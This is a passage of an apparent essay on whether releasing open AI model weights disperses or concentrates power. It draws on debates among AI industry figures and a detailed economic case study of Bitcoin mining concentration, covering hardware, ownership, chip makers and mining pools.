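His point about diversity is harder for Amodei to answer. Adapting a released model takes far less compute than training one, so a university or newspaper that could never build a frontier model may still change how an existing one treats a contested subject. That spreads the power to encode values, even if the profits go to chip owners.

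By November LeCun had turned to Amodei's motives, writing that Amodei had long hyped the dangers "so that open models would be made illegal", according to Faisal's *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (2026). But Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei had opposed a ban in July and accepted that open models can widen access, competition and customers' control.

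None of the reported replies directly addresses Amodei's claim about compute. The critics mostly responded to an argument for regulation, and left open whether free models would disperse power or just enrich the owners of data centres.

### What the speakers stood to gain

Amodei's company, Anthropic, has a commercial interest in the belief that open weights do little to disperse power, because it sells access to closed models and good free ones threaten its revenue. Kahn reports that this revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August. Ma (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* that both Anthropic and OpenAI were heading for stock market listings.

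Baker runs the investment firm Atreides Management. Superinvestors' *Gavin Baker* lists the firm's holdings at the end of 2025, including two Nvidia entries worth about $1 billion together and several makers of networking and storage equipment. Such filings can include options that pay out when a share falls, so his net position isn't clear from the list. He was also an early investor in SpaceX, which now owns Anthropic's competitor xAI. If Amodei is right that open weights shift profits towards hardware, Baker's fund may profit from the policy he recommends.

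Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in technology start-ups, and many start-ups would rather build on free models than pay for closed ones. He also co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) reported that in July he defended American companies that had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, including the coding start-up Cursor.

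LeCun has a new company, AMI Labs, and described its plans to Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. AMI Labs competes with Anthropic for investors and researchers, and rules written for frontier labs could eventually cover it. But his views predate the company. He argued hard for releasing the model Llama 2 when he was at Meta, according to French Tech Journal.

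### Giving technology away on purpose

Some critics argue that large firms release technology openly because they expect this to make the scarce inputs they own more valuable.

In the worked example, chip owners can supply 90 million answers a day, and releasing the model earns them an extra 3 cents on each, or $2.7 million a day in total. A firm with a third of the chips gains $900,000 a day. It could pay for a model, give it away and still profit if developing and updating the model costs less than that. The company that had only the model to sell loses $3.6 million a day.

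In 2002, Spolsky explained IBM's support for open-source software the same way. IBM was becoming a consulting business, and clients who paid less for software had more to spend on consultants. Google's free release of the Android phone operating system is a later, better-known example.

The fullest version of this argument about AI is *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, which David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West published in *Nature* in 2024. They examined what openness changes in each part of an AI system (models, data, labour, programming frameworks and computing power). They found benefits in letting outsiders inspect, reuse and build on a system. But they concluded that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power in AI, and that companies often use talk of openness in ways that increase that concentration, for instance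 to argue for lighter regulation.

Programming frameworks are their clearest case. Meta created PyTorch and Google created TensorFlow, free toolkits that developers use to build and train models. When a company's toolkit becomes the standard, outsiders' improvements fit easily into its own products, and new recruits already know its tools. Open software can also depend on a closed layer. Much AI software relies on CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary programming platform, which works only with Nvidia's chips.

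This is good evidence that companies profit from openness, but weaker evidence that openness increases concentration, because Widder, Whittaker and West didn't measure how concentrated the industry would have been if PyTorch had stayed inside Meta. PyTorch also fits poorly with the view that firms release technology to dominate, because Meta's rivals use it freely, Meta handed it to an independent foundation in 2022, and Meta still fell behind in AI.

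Elizabeth Seger and colleagues had made a milder form of the argument in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a report mainly about safety. They thought releasing a model would spread influence over AI only to a limited extent, because few people have the resources to develop or run one at scale. They suggested more direct methods, such as giving the public a say in decisions about AI.

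Christopher Foster's *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) compares open release to outsourcing in a supply chain. The leading firm lets others adapt its technology to each industry, and may keep considerable control over them because they all build on that technology. Foster criticizes the leading firms' power, but allows that their race for technological leadership could benefit the firms and countries behind them, because the leaders give away more than they would if any of them felt secure.

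The July letter on open weights closely fits Spolsky's advice. Free models complement Nvidia's chips, and Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rallied other large companies to sign the letter. Scott (2026) goes further in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, arguing that the industry's seemingly opposed letters point towards the same future.

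A selfish motive doesn't determine the effect, though. Microsoft wanted cheap PCs for its own reasons, and millions of people got them. The strategy can also backfire. Spolsky's example was Sun Microsystems, which sold computers but helped to commoditise them by promoting Java, a programming language designed to run on anybody's computer.

### Moving power and concentrating it

Even if Amodei is right that open weights shift power, the shift concentrates power only if fewer owners hold it afterwards than before.

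In one case in the worked example, chip owners collect the full 6 cents. If ten equal firms own the chips, the profit that went to one company now goes to ten. The HHI falls from 10,000 for the model to 1,000 for the chips, although users save nothing. But if ten equal developers had shared the profit from their models and two equal firms owned all the chips, openness would make profit more concentrated, raising the HHI from 1,000 to 5,000.

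The number of owners also affects how much power they gain along with the profit. If thousands of people owned AI chips, each might earn a good return during a shortage and still have no control over the market. With three or four owners, each could keep the price up by building less, and a customer whom all of them refused would have no other supplier.

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier on Security, 2026) gives some support to the more hopeful case. It describes the best models as basically commodities, with free competitors only a few months behind. It says the large free models run on private clouds and high-end servers, and the smaller ones on a laptop or even a phone. If machines like these can do most useful work, a great many ordinary computer owners will be among those who gain power. But the remaining work, which needs a data centre,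 may be the work that confers political or military power.

Compute is not enough by itself, either. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, only five companies have been able to spend the billions needed for a cutting-edge model, and three of them are not succeeding despite the money. Meta and xAI trailed despite enormous budgets. Skill was scarce too. An open model of frontier quality would give such companies what they lacked, making their chips more valuable and giving the leading labs stronger competitors.

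Amodei's argument is most convincing when the same firm leads in both models and chips. If that firm releases its model weights, profit moves from its model business to its chip business, and newcomers still have to rent machines from the firm they hope to compete with.

The kind of power also changes, because a chip owner decides who can run a model and at what price, rather than which values it encodes. Bitcoin miners have depended on their suppliers in a similar way since 2009, because they have to buy machines and electricity even though nobody can take away their copy of the software.

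## Does free entry keep miners small?

Bitcoin mining is a good test of the entry step in the dispersal argument, because the network pays a newcomer the same expected reward per guess as an established firm. If open rules were enough to keep producers small, miners should be small.

Industrial firms now produce most of the hashrate, so miners are no longer small in absolute terms. But whether a few firms hold most of the hashrate is a separate question, and the evidence that free entry limits this concentration is stronger than the size of their warehouses suggests.

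### From home computers to warehouses

When Bitcoin started in January 2009, people mined with the ordinary processors in their own computers. By October 2010 some had switched to graphics cards, which can make many guesses at once. In 2011 miners began to use FPGAs, chips that the owner can reconfigure. These were faster and used less power, but took more work to set up. Manufacturers announced the first ASICs, chips built for a single task, in 2012 and delivered them in 2013. ASICs quickly made all the earlier machines obsolete, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025).

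Because the total reward is fixed, a miner who kept the same graphics card while the network's hashrate grew a hundredfold earned a hundredth as many bitcoin, with the same power bill. To stay in business, miners needed something different at each stage:

| Period | Machine | What was scarce |
|---|---|---|
| 2009–2010 | Home computer | Interest in Bitcoin and the skill to run early software |
| 2010–2011 | Graphics card | Knowing how to mine with one |
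| 2011–2012 | FPGA | Skill in configuring the chip |
| From 2013 | ASIC | Prompt delivery of the newest chips |
| Since about 2021 | Large sites full of ASICs | Cheap power, places to use it, and capital |

Electricity makes up more than 80% of mining firms' cash operating costs. Firms in the Cambridge survey paid a median of 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. In September 2025, miners earned slightly less than 5.5 cents a day for each trillion guesses per second, according to TheEnergyMag (2025), a trade publication. A machine of average efficiency for June 2024 uses about 0.68 kilowatt-hours a day to guess at that rate. That electricity costs 3 cents at the median price, leaving about 2.5 cents for the machine and all other costs. Someone who pays 15 cents per kilowatt-hour at home would spend 10 cents on electricity to earn the same 5.5 cents.

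That machine breaks even when power costs about 8 cents, and one that needs half as much electricity breaks even at about 16 cents. So a home miner can make up for expensive power with a more efficient machine, but only until warehouse operators have bought the same one.

Capital became more important after China banned mining in 2021, which briefly removed about half of the network's hashrate. TheEnergyMag's *Public Miners Shed 21% of Bitcoin Hashrate as AI Revenue Accelerates* describes how publicly listed companies then raced to raise money, acquire power sites and order successive generations of ASICs. When the Cambridge researchers asked firms what held back their growth, 47% rated a lack of places to deploy machines as at least a high constraint, and 45% said the same of logistical problems such as chip shortages and late deliveries. 40% were worried about access to loans. By 2026 Alexander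 Neumueller, who led the research, was saying that power was "becoming a scarce commodity", according to TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix*.

A newcomer with enough money can still enter. Cango started mining in late 2024, and its deployed capacity reached 50 exahashes per second in 2025, nearly 5% of the network. Leaving is harder, which weakens the threat of entry that Baumol's theory relies on. A miner who gave up in 2010 could use the graphics card for games. An ASIC is useful only to another miner, and when mining turns unprofitable, the other miners want to sell too. Cango had to shrink almost as fast as it had grown, and TheEnergyMag estimated that its working hashrate fell by 63% in the first half of 2026.

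### The first miners

Blackburn, Huber and colleagues (2022) found, in *Cooperation among an anonymous group protected Bitcoin during failures of decentralization*, that very few people did most of the early mining, so mining seems to have been concentrated even before ASICs.

The researchers studied the period from Bitcoin's launch to 9 February 2011, when its price first reached one dollar. Users receive coins at addresses, which work as pseudonyms, and one person can have thousands of them. To work out which addresses belonged to the same person, the researchers used patterns that the early mining software left in seemingly meaningless strings of data, as well as users' mistakes, such as making one payment from several addresses. They checked their results against forum posts in which people revealed their own addresses. The method was right for more than 99% of the pairs that shared an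 owner and more than 99% of the pairs that didn't.

Sixty-four miners produced most of the bitcoin in those two years, although an earlier study had estimated about 75,000 participants. Nakamoto mined about 1.1 million coins, and the next largest miner mined 188,000.

The figure of 64 overstates how dispersed early mining was on a given day, because people came and went. Blackburn and colleagues counted how often one or two miners found several blocks in a row. When they left out Nakamoto, such streaks were about as common as in a network of five equal miners. The second-largest miner was among the first to use graphics cards, and could have carried out a majority attack during five six-hour periods in October 2010. Another 27 miners, not counting Nakamoto, each found most of the blocks in at least one stretch of six or more. Some of these stretches were probably luck, since a miner with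 a fifth of the hashrate has about a 1.7% chance of finding at least four of any given six blocks. The researchers found no sign that anyone used such an opportunity to attack.

In 2009, anyone with a computer already had the equipment to mine Bitcoin, but few people had heard of it and the coins were worth almost nothing. As the price rose from less than a cent to a dollar, thousands of small miners joined. In the first four of the six intervals that Blackburn and colleagues studied, 33 people earned 70% of the new coins. Over all six, it took more than a thousand people to account for 70%. This is good evidence that free entry disperses mining when people have a reason to enter and already own the equipment.

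### How a small cost advantage becomes a large share

By the time ASICs had taken over, miners' costs were no longer similar. *Bitcoin: A Natural Oligopoly* (Arnosti and Weinberg, 2018) analyzes the effects of such cost differences.

In their model, miners compete for a fixed reward, which we set to 1. Miner *i* buys hashrate *q_i* at a price of *c_i* per unit and receives a share of the reward, *x_i*, equal to its share of the total hashrate, *Q*.

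One force in the model favours dispersal. A new machine takes rewards from every machine already running, including those its owner already has. A newcomer who adds one unit of hashrate gains about 1/*Q* of the total reward, where *Q* is the network's hashrate. A miner who already has 20% of the network gains only 80% of that, because a fifth of the new machine's earnings come from the miner's other machines. In general, a miner with share *x_i* of the network gains (1 − *x_i*)/*Q*.

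A miner keeps buying until the gain from the next unit equals its cost:

(1 − *x_i*)/*Q* = *c_i*

Write *c\** for 1/*Q*, the reward per unit of hashrate. Rearranging gives *x_i* = 1 − *c_i*/*c\**. A miner whose cost is above *c\** would lose money on its first machine and stays out, so the full result is:

*x_i* = max(0, 1 − *c_i*/*c\**)

Each miner's share is the percentage by which its cost is below the break-even cost, *c\**. The shares must add up to one, and this determines *c\**.

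Take five miners with a cost of 1 each. By symmetry each holds 20%, so 1 − 1/*c\** = 0.2 and *c\** is 1.25. Anyone whose costs are 25% higher than theirs, or more, stays out. The outcome for a sixth miner depends on its cost:

| Sixth miner's cost | Break-even cost *c\** | Share of each of the first five | Sixth miner's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 or more | 1.25 | 20% | 0 |
| 1.20 | 1.24 | 19.4% | 3.2% |
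| 1.00 | 1.20 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 0.80 | 1.16 | 13.8% | 31.0% |

A 20% cost advantage gives the sixth miner more than twice the share of any rival. Nobody keeps the rivals out, and they don't lose money, but they stop expanding at a smaller size.

According to Arnosti and Weinberg, a miner stays out if the percentages by which each cheaper rival's costs are below its own add up to 100 or more. For example, it stays out if three rivals have costs 20% lower and five have costs 10% lower (60 + 50 = 110). In another of their examples, no miner's costs are more than twice the lowest, yet only seven miners take part, however many would like to, and the top two hold over two-thirds of the hashrate.

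The same equation gives miners' profits. A miner with share *x* of the hashrate earns a fraction *x* of the reward and spends *x*(1 − *x*) of it on hashrate, which leaves a profit of *x*². The squared shares add up to the HHI divided by 10,000, so in this model the HHI measures how much profit competition fails to remove. Five equal miners together keep 20% of the reward as profit, and a hundred equal miners keep 1%.

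Free entry can keep miners small, but only if a great many people can buy power and machines on almost identical terms. If a hundred miners have exactly the same costs, each gets 1% of the rewards, and anyone else whose costs are just over 1% higher stays out. Arnosti and Weinberg doubted that enough people could get such similar terms, because electricity is hard to transport and its price varies so much from place to place.

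### When size itself is an advantage

The argument so far assumes that a miner's cost per unit is the same however much it buys, but large miners may get discounts on machines and pay less per machine for buildings and cooling. They also lose fewer blocks when two miners find one at almost the same moment. Whoever finds the next block usually decides which of the two counts, and a large miner is more likely to find that next block and will choose its own earlier one.

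Arnosti and Weinberg represent all these advantages with one number, α, by making rewards proportional to *q_i* raised to the power α. If α is 1, the model is the same as the earlier one. If α is 1.05, a miner that doubles its spending gets about 2.07 times the weight in the competition instead of 2.

The miner's spending in equilibrium is now α*x_i*(1 − *x_i*). It won't take part at a loss, so this can't exceed its reward, *x_i*. Dividing both sides by *x_i* and rearranging gives:

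*x_i* ≥ 1 − 1/α

No miner can survive with a smaller share than that. When α is 1.05, the minimum is about 4.8%, so at most 21 miners can take part, even if their costs are identical. When α is 1.1, at most 11 can.

Economies of scale can also protect an inefficient firm. In the earlier model, a newcomer with lower costs always enters. Now suppose α is 1.25, a strong advantage of scale, and five equal miners hold 20% each. A formula in the paper implies that a newcomer with 16% lower costs may still stay out, because it could cover its costs only by becoming large at once. The threat of entry, which disciplines firms in Baumol's theory, then barely constrains the existing miners.

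We don't know the true value of α. Real mining has many more than 21 participants, which suggests either that α is very close to 1 or that the model leaves out something important. Pools partly explain the larger number of miners, because they remove some disadvantages of being small. The model also treats mining as a one-time purchase and lets every miner buy as much power as it likes at the same price.

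### When better machines help small miners

*Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies* (Capponi, Ólafsson and Alsabah, 2021) drops the assumption of unlimited electricity and reaches a much more hopeful result. Miners usually sign contracts with energy companies that cap how much electricity they can use. A miner with a cheap hydroelectric supply can't double in size if the dam has no spare capacity.

The model represents this limit as a cost that rises with the miner's own hashrate. If *h_i* is that hashrate and γ measures how tight the limit is, the condition for buying the next unit becomes:

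(1 − *x_i*) × *c\** = *c_i* + γ*h_i*

When γ is zero, this is Arnosti and Weinberg's condition. When γ is positive, the miners with the lowest costs reach their capacity limits first and stop growing, which leaves some of the reward to others. A higher bitcoin price then helps small miners, because the large ones can't expand much, so smaller ones grow and new ones enter. Without capacity limits, a higher price would make all existing miners grow in proportion.

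Capponi and colleagues chose figures to match the Bitcoin network between January 2020 and April 2021. They assumed 20 miners, with costs spread evenly from about 3.6 to 16.7 cents a day per trillion guesses per second. Under Arnosti and Weinberg's formula, only the four miners with the lowest costs would operate, with shares of 42%, 31%, 19% and 8%. Adding the capacity limit reduces the largest share to about 10%, and the miner with the highest costs only just breaks even.

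The comparison doesn't test the model, though, because Capponi and colleagues chose the strength of the limit so that all 20 miners would be active at the network's actual hashrate. They report similar results when they assumed 10 or 50 miners.

Their other main result is that better hardware disperses mining in their model, because the miners furthest behind gain the most from catching up, while the leaders are already efficient and have little spare electricity. Before competing, each miner decides how many of its old machines to replace with the latest model, which outside manufacturers sell to everyone. Suppose the latest machine lowers the cost of a unit of hashrate to 4 cents, and two miners currently pay 5 cents and 9 cents. If each closes half of the gap to 4 cents, their costs fall to 4.5 and 6.5 cents. The less efficient miner used to pay 80% more than its rival and now pays 44%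 more, so its share of mining grows.

This works if the laggards are behind because their machines are old. In the model, a miner that replaces all its machines reaches the same cost as anyone else, apart from the expense of switching. But if two miners use identical machines and one pays twice as much for electricity, that miner still pays twice as much per guess after both upgrade. New machines may also reach large miners first. Capponi and colleagues note that small miners in earlier Cambridge surveys reported trouble raising money for new machines and getting them on time. The model allows for this by giving inefficient miners higher switching costs, but it doesn't include a queue for deliveries.

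Capponi and colleagues found some evidence for capacity limits. When the mining reward rose by 10% in one quarter, hashrate in the next quarter rose by only about 3% more than it otherwise would have. If miners could expand freely, we would expect a figure closer to 10%. But a site can take more than three months to build, so part of the shortfall may be due to delay rather than a lasting limit.

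### Who owns the machines

For years researchers had data mostly on mining pools, not on the owners of the machines. Makarov and Schoar (2021), in *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market*, traced the bitcoin payments from pools to their miners, which are recorded on the public blockchain. Pools pay out in different ways, so the researchers wrote a separate tracing program for each pool. By the end of 2020, the 20 largest pools received close to 90% of all mining rewards. Makarov and Schoar covered most of these pools and could trace about 90% of what those pools earned.

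The top 10% of miners had 90% of the capacity, and the top 0.1%, about 50 miners, had close to half. These shares are so high partly because the count includes many tiny miners. If ten thousand hobbyists each started mining with one old machine, the top 0.1% would include more miners and hold a larger share, even though no large miner had grown.

The number of miners needed to reach half of the capacity, which is the Nakamoto coefficient for ownership, is more informative. Makarov and Schoar estimate that it was 55 to 60 at the end of 2020, after allowing for the pools they couldn't trace. If those miners were equal in size, each would have less than 1% of the network.

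The true number could be lower. About half of the capacity belonged to miners who had their rewards sent straight to addresses at an exchange, a company where people trade bitcoin. Makarov and Schoar couldn't tell which of those addresses had the same owner, so they counted each address as a separate miner.

They also found that concentration varies with the bitcoin price. Between 2015 and 2017 it usually took fewer than 50 miners to make up half of mining capacity. After the price boom of 2017 it took as many as 250, and by the end of 2020 the figure (before the allowance for missing pools) was below 50 again. Concentration also rose after the block reward halved in 2016 and 2020. Small miners entered and left, while the large ones mostly stayed.

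This pattern fits Capponi and colleagues' model better than Arnosti and Weinberg's, in which the size of the reward doesn't affect who takes part. It doesn't fit perfectly. At the end of 2020 a block was worth roughly as many dollars as at the start of 2018, yet far fewer miners held half of the capacity. Small miners may not have had time to return, because the price had only just recovered. Either way, small miners leave first when rewards fall, so free entry disperses capacity least when rewards are low.

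The Cambridge survey measured ownership by asking the firms themselves. Its 49 respondents ran 48% of the network's hashrate in June 2024. They weren't necessarily the 49 largest firms, so the 49 largest must have had at least that much. This roughly agrees with Makarov and Schoar's count from more than three years earlier, despite China's intervening ban on mining. The survey reached American firms much more easily than Russian or Chinese ones, but that bias can't reduce the share these 49 firms held.

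Listed companies publish their output, so we have newer figures for them. Their share of hashrate grew from 22% in September 2024 to 31.6% a year later (TheEnergyMag, 2025). In the second quarter of 2026, a somewhat larger group of listed companies had about a third of the network's hashrate, 319 of 957 exahashes per second. Their combined hashrate had fallen by 13% in six months as some switched power to AI work, but the network shrank too, so their share barely changed.

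Around June 2026 the three largest listed miners were MARA with 72.2 exahashes per second, Bitdeer with 65.5 and CleanSpark with 46.2, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Bitcoin Mining Hashrate*. These rates come to about 7.5%, 6.8% and 4.8% of the network. The three largest pools found 64% of the blocks in the October week.

An HHI can never exceed 100 times the largest percentage share. If no private miner is bigger than MARA, the HHI for ownership is therefore at most 750, well below the 1,000 that marks moderate concentration. That assumption is hard to check because about two-thirds of the hashrate belongs to private firms, individuals and governments that publish little. But if only one hidden miner were bigger than MARA, it would need at least 20% of the network to bring the HHI to 1,000.

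On the evidence we have, machine ownership has not become the natural oligopoly that was predicted. Free entry has not kept mining viable for people who pay ordinary household prices for power, but it seems to have kept any one owner from dominating, helped by cheap electricity being spread in limited amounts across thousands of places.

### Who makes the chips

The manufacture of mining machines is much more concentrated than their ownership. In the Cambridge survey, Bitmain machines produced 82% of the respondents' hashrate, MicroBT machines 15%, Canaan machines 2.1% and all other machines 0.9%. The HHI is about 6,950, more than nine times the ceiling for ownership, and the Nakamoto coefficient is 1. These figures describe machines already in use, mostly at American sites, so they may differ from shares of current sales.

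Anyone may design a Bitcoin ASIC, because the puzzle it solves is public. But a manufacturer has to pay for the design before it sells any machines, and it has to secure production capacity at one of the few factories that can make advanced chips. The first ASICs were 130-nanometre chips, and by 2024 the most advanced were 3-nanometre. A manufacturer can use a good chip design in a million machines, while a miner needs another supply of cheap power for each extra site.

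A later version of Arnosti and Weinberg's paper, which Capponi and colleagues summarise, lets every miner in the model also make hardware. In equilibrium, one producer supplies all the others, and the miners' shares follow the same formula as before. A chip monopoly can therefore coexist with a fairly dispersed mining industry, much as Microsoft's near-monopoly coexisted with many PC makers.

The chip maker's power seems to depend on demand for its machines. When miners rushed to expand during the shortage of early 2021, Bitmain doubled its prices and sold machines months before it could ship them. By September 2025 miners had cut back their orders, and Bitmain and Bitdeer were mining with their own unsold machines.

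Competition among chip manufacturers has also grown a little. TheEnergyMag's *Estimating Bitcoin's Hashprice and ASIC Market Growth* (2025) reported that chips were no longer improving as fast, which gave new manufacturers a chance to catch up. It named Block, Jack Dorsey's company; Auradine, which MARA backs; and Bitdeer. But these challengers had wealthy founders or large mining firms behind them, so entry is far less open than it was in 2009.

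Bitdeer is also a problem for the hopeful model, in which Capponi and colleagues assumed that chip makers and miners are separate companies. That was broadly true in 2021, and Bitmain had said in 2018 that 95% of its revenue came from selling machines. Bitdeer now mines with chips of its own design. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, its working hashrate rose by 44%, while the hashrate of the other listed miners TheEnergyMag tracks fell by 21%. A manufacturer that mines can take the newest machines at cost and sell rivals whatever it doesn't need. If Bitmain did this on a large scale, small miners could no longer count on better hardware to help them catch up.

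## How much power do mining pools and governments hold over miners?

Dozens of firms own the machines that mine Bitcoin, but a few mining pools choose which payments most of those machines process. Miners accept this because mining on their own would make their income unpredictable.

### Why miners join pools

The network adds about 52,560 blocks a year, so a miner with 0.001% of the hashrate, or about 50 modern machines in late November 2026, can expect to find one roughly every two years. Such a miner has to pay for electricity every month but has a 59% chance of finding no blocks in a year (e^−0.5256, from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.5256).

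Few miners risk mining alone. EconoTimes' *Independent Bitcoin Miners Find 41 Blocks So Far in 2026* (2026) counted 41 blocks found by independent miners up to 28 November, out of roughly 48,000.

A pool doesn't have to be large to even out luck. A pool with 3% of the hashrate finds about 130 blocks a month, and luck typically moves that number by about 9% either way. For a pool with 27%, the variation is about 3%. Most miners could probably accept 9%, so evening out luck doesn't fully explain why the leading pools are so big.

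How pools pay miners explains more. Under the two common fixed methods, pay-per-share (PPS) and full pay-per-share (FPPS), the operator pays miners what their guesses are worth on average, whether or not the pool finds a block. According to BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026), the PPS rate from 27 November was 0.000433 bitcoin a day, then about $26, for each thousand trillion guesses per second. FPPS adds an average share of transaction fees, worth about 0.6% more.

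These methods shift the risk of bad luck from miners to the pool operator, who needs reserves to survive a bad run. ForkLog cites an estimate by the exchange BitMEX that a pool with 5% of the hashrate needs 500 bitcoin to be safe, about $30 million at late November prices. That seems reasonable, since luck typically changes such a pool's yearly income by about 160 bitcoin. Because these swings grow with the square root of a pool's size, a pool a quarter as large needs half the reserve but has only a quarter of the income to fund it.

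Anyone can start a pool, but an operator without a lot of capital or a rich backer will struggle to offer the steady pay that miners expect.

### What the operator controls

A pool's operator writes the block template and, in most pools, holds the miners' earnings until it pays them out. It doesn't own the machines, and their owners can switch them to another pool within minutes.

While they stay in a pool, though, miners know little about what they are working on. Most pools send out work through a protocol called Stratum V1. *Block Template Similarities between Mining Pools* (b10c, 2024) explains that a Stratum job usually contains 12 or 13 hashes that together stand for thousands of payments, rather than the list of payments itself. Those hashes are all a machine needs to start guessing.

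Hashrate Index gives the following shares for the week to early October 2026. Most details about each pool come from Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Pools for 2026*.

| Pool | Owner or main customers | Share of blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry USA | Digital Currency Group, an American firm, backs it | 26.6% |
| AntPool | The chip maker Bitmain owns it | 21.0% |
| F2Pool | Strong in Central Asia | 16.4% |
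| ViaBTC | Strong in Russia; Bitmain supported it at first | 9.8% |
| SpiderPool | Large mining firms | 7.0% |
| SecPool | Mostly Asian miners | 4.2% |
| MARA Pool | The listed miner MARA runs it | 3.8% |
| Luxor | American firm that also sells mining software | 3.5% |
| OCEAN | Miners who want to write their own templates | 2.9% |
| All others | | 4.9% |

In October, the HHI was about 1,620, which counts as moderately concentrated, and the Nakamoto coefficient was 3. In June, D-Central calculated an HHI between 1,478 and 1,573, depending on whether it used the last week, month, quarter or year, and a coefficient of 3 for each period. Luck alone typically moves a weekly HHI by about 55 points, so the higher October figure is weak evidence of a rising trend.

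### Pools behind pools

These figures count each label as a separate pool. The pseudonymous developer b10c has gathered good evidence that many aren't separate.

In April 2024 b10c reported that several smaller pools sometimes sent out the same template as AntPool and moved the same payments to the front. To check this, b10c recorded 690,000 jobs from 24 pools and pool configurations between June and September 2024 and compared the hashes in the pools' latest jobs every five minutes. Each hash in a job can cover twice as many payments as the one before, so b10c gave more weight to matches on later hashes. Two pools that match on the first seven of ten hashes score only about 12.5%, because the last three cover most of the payments.

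Two pools running unmodified software scored 1% with each other. AntPool scored 99% with Poolin and 98% with BTC.com. Braiins scored 89% with Ultimus and about 32% with AntPool, perhaps because their templates came from two connected computers that received the same instructions about which payments to favour.

A software bug provided even better evidence that some pools do not operate independently. On four occasions between December 2024 and March 2025, AntPool and several other pools sent miners jobs that claimed more new bitcoin than the rules allow. *Invalid mining jobs by AntPool & friends during forks* (b10c, 2025) found that on 6 December, AntPool, Poolin and Binance Pool all claimed exactly 0.1596094 bitcoin too much. Independent operators would be very unlikely to make the same mistake within seconds of one another.

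The payment flows are less convincing on their own. Protos' *New research suggests Bitcoin mining centralized around Bitmain* describes how another researcher, Mononaut, traced block rewards from AntPool, Binance Pool, Braiins, F2Pool and others to what appeared to be a shared custodian. But F2Pool builds its own templates, and b10c found no match between them and anyone else's, so pools can share a custodian without one controlling another.

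The evidence shows that several pools get their work from a common source, but not who owns them. In 2024 b10c wrote that nobody had proved a single entity was behind the group, but by March 2025 b10c agreed with another observer that the same entity operated the pools with the shared bug. The copying isn't always exact. When SpiderPool produced two competing blocks in August 2026, the pools in the group didn't all build on the same one. In *SpiderPool mines two blocks at same height 963853*, b10c (2026) suspected that Poolin and AntPool were using different but connected computers.

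A small pool has a reason to pass on work from a larger pool such as AntPool. If AntPool also takes on the risk of finding fewer blocks than expected, the small pool can offer miners fixed pay without holding the reserves to cover that risk. The scarcity of capital would then be bringing nominally separate pools under one operator.

The 2025 study attributes 19% of the hashrate to AntPool by label, but more than 30% to the group. The group's share was about 40% in 2023 and early 2024. Counting the group as one, six template writers produced 96% to 99% of all blocks. By contrast, b10c found that the six largest pools had less than 65% in May 2017.

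If the group's members are still the same, the October figures change a lot:

| How the pools are counted | Largest share | HHI | Nakamoto coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| By label | 26.6% (Foundry) | 1,620 | 3 |
| AntPool's group as one pool | 31.7% | 2,150 | 2 |
| The same, with SpiderPool in the group | 38.8% | 2,600 | 2 |

The last row tests how much the group's membership matters, since b10c considers the evidence that SpiderPool belongs to the group insufficient. The middle row is probably the best estimate. It puts the market in the highly concentrated range instead of the moderately concentrated one, even though ownership of the mining machines is unchanged.

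### Does leaving discipline a pool?

Miners switch between pools. According to Hashrate Index, Foundry's share of blocks fell from 31.6% to 26.6% between mid-May and early October 2026, while AntPool's rose from 15.3% to 21.0%. Luck in finding blocks is unlikely to explain all of that change.

The best example of miners leaving a pool because it had grown too powerful is GHash.io, which briefly passed half of Bitcoin's hashrate in 2014. Bitcoin users protested, some miners withdrew their machines, and the pool's share fell below half within weeks. The pool also promised to stay below 40%. Spark notes that no attack took place. Miners had a selfish reason to act, since fear of an attack could lower the value of the coins they earned.

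But miners could act only because they could see GHash.io's share of mining power. A pool that reached 51% under six different names might not alarm anyone. Switching from AntPool to Poolin also changes little if both send miners the same block template. Protos' *Troubling new Bitcoin research into Bitmain mining proxies* reports that many miners rarely, if ever, switch away from templates that Bitmain leads.

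Large miners hardly need a pool, since a firm with 5% of the network finds about seven blocks a day. b10c thinks some of the big American companies that use Foundry could mine alone, so Foundry has good reason to keep them happy. Miners' threat to leave may be more credible now that machine ownership is no longer spread among hobbyists.

The economics of mining may also limit the power of large pools. *Decentralized Mining in Centralized Pools* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2021) reports that large pools charge higher fees, attract fewer miners relative to their size and grow more slowly. Size alone gives a pool little advantage because miners can steady their income about as well by splitting their machines among several small pools as by joining one large one. Large pools also gain less than small ones from cutting fees to attract new machines. Those machines raise the mining difficulty rather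 than the number of blocks, so every existing machine earns less, and a large pool has more existing machines.

Foundry's history roughly fits the theory, since its share reached 30% in January 2023 and was still at that level in April 2025. But the theory isn't settled. *Cryptocurrency, Mining Pools' Concentration, and Asset Prices* (Datta and Hodor, 2023) derives the opposite result, that larger pools charge lower fees. Fixed payouts also weaken the argument, because a miner who receives steady pay from one pool doesn't need to spread machines across several, and because they give an advantage to the operator with the largest reserves. If one operator can supply block templates to many pools, its influence can also keep growing even when the growth of each pool is limited.

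Datta and Hodor also found that higher pool concentration was associated with a lower and more volatile bitcoin price between 2018 and 2020. If concentration lowers the price, all miners have a reason to prevent concentration. But their model assumes that the current price doesn't affect concentration. It may, because Makarov and Schoar found that small miners leave when rewards fall.

### When users overruled most of the hashrate

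In 2017 pools with most of the hashrate backed a change to Bitcoin's rules and failed to get it.

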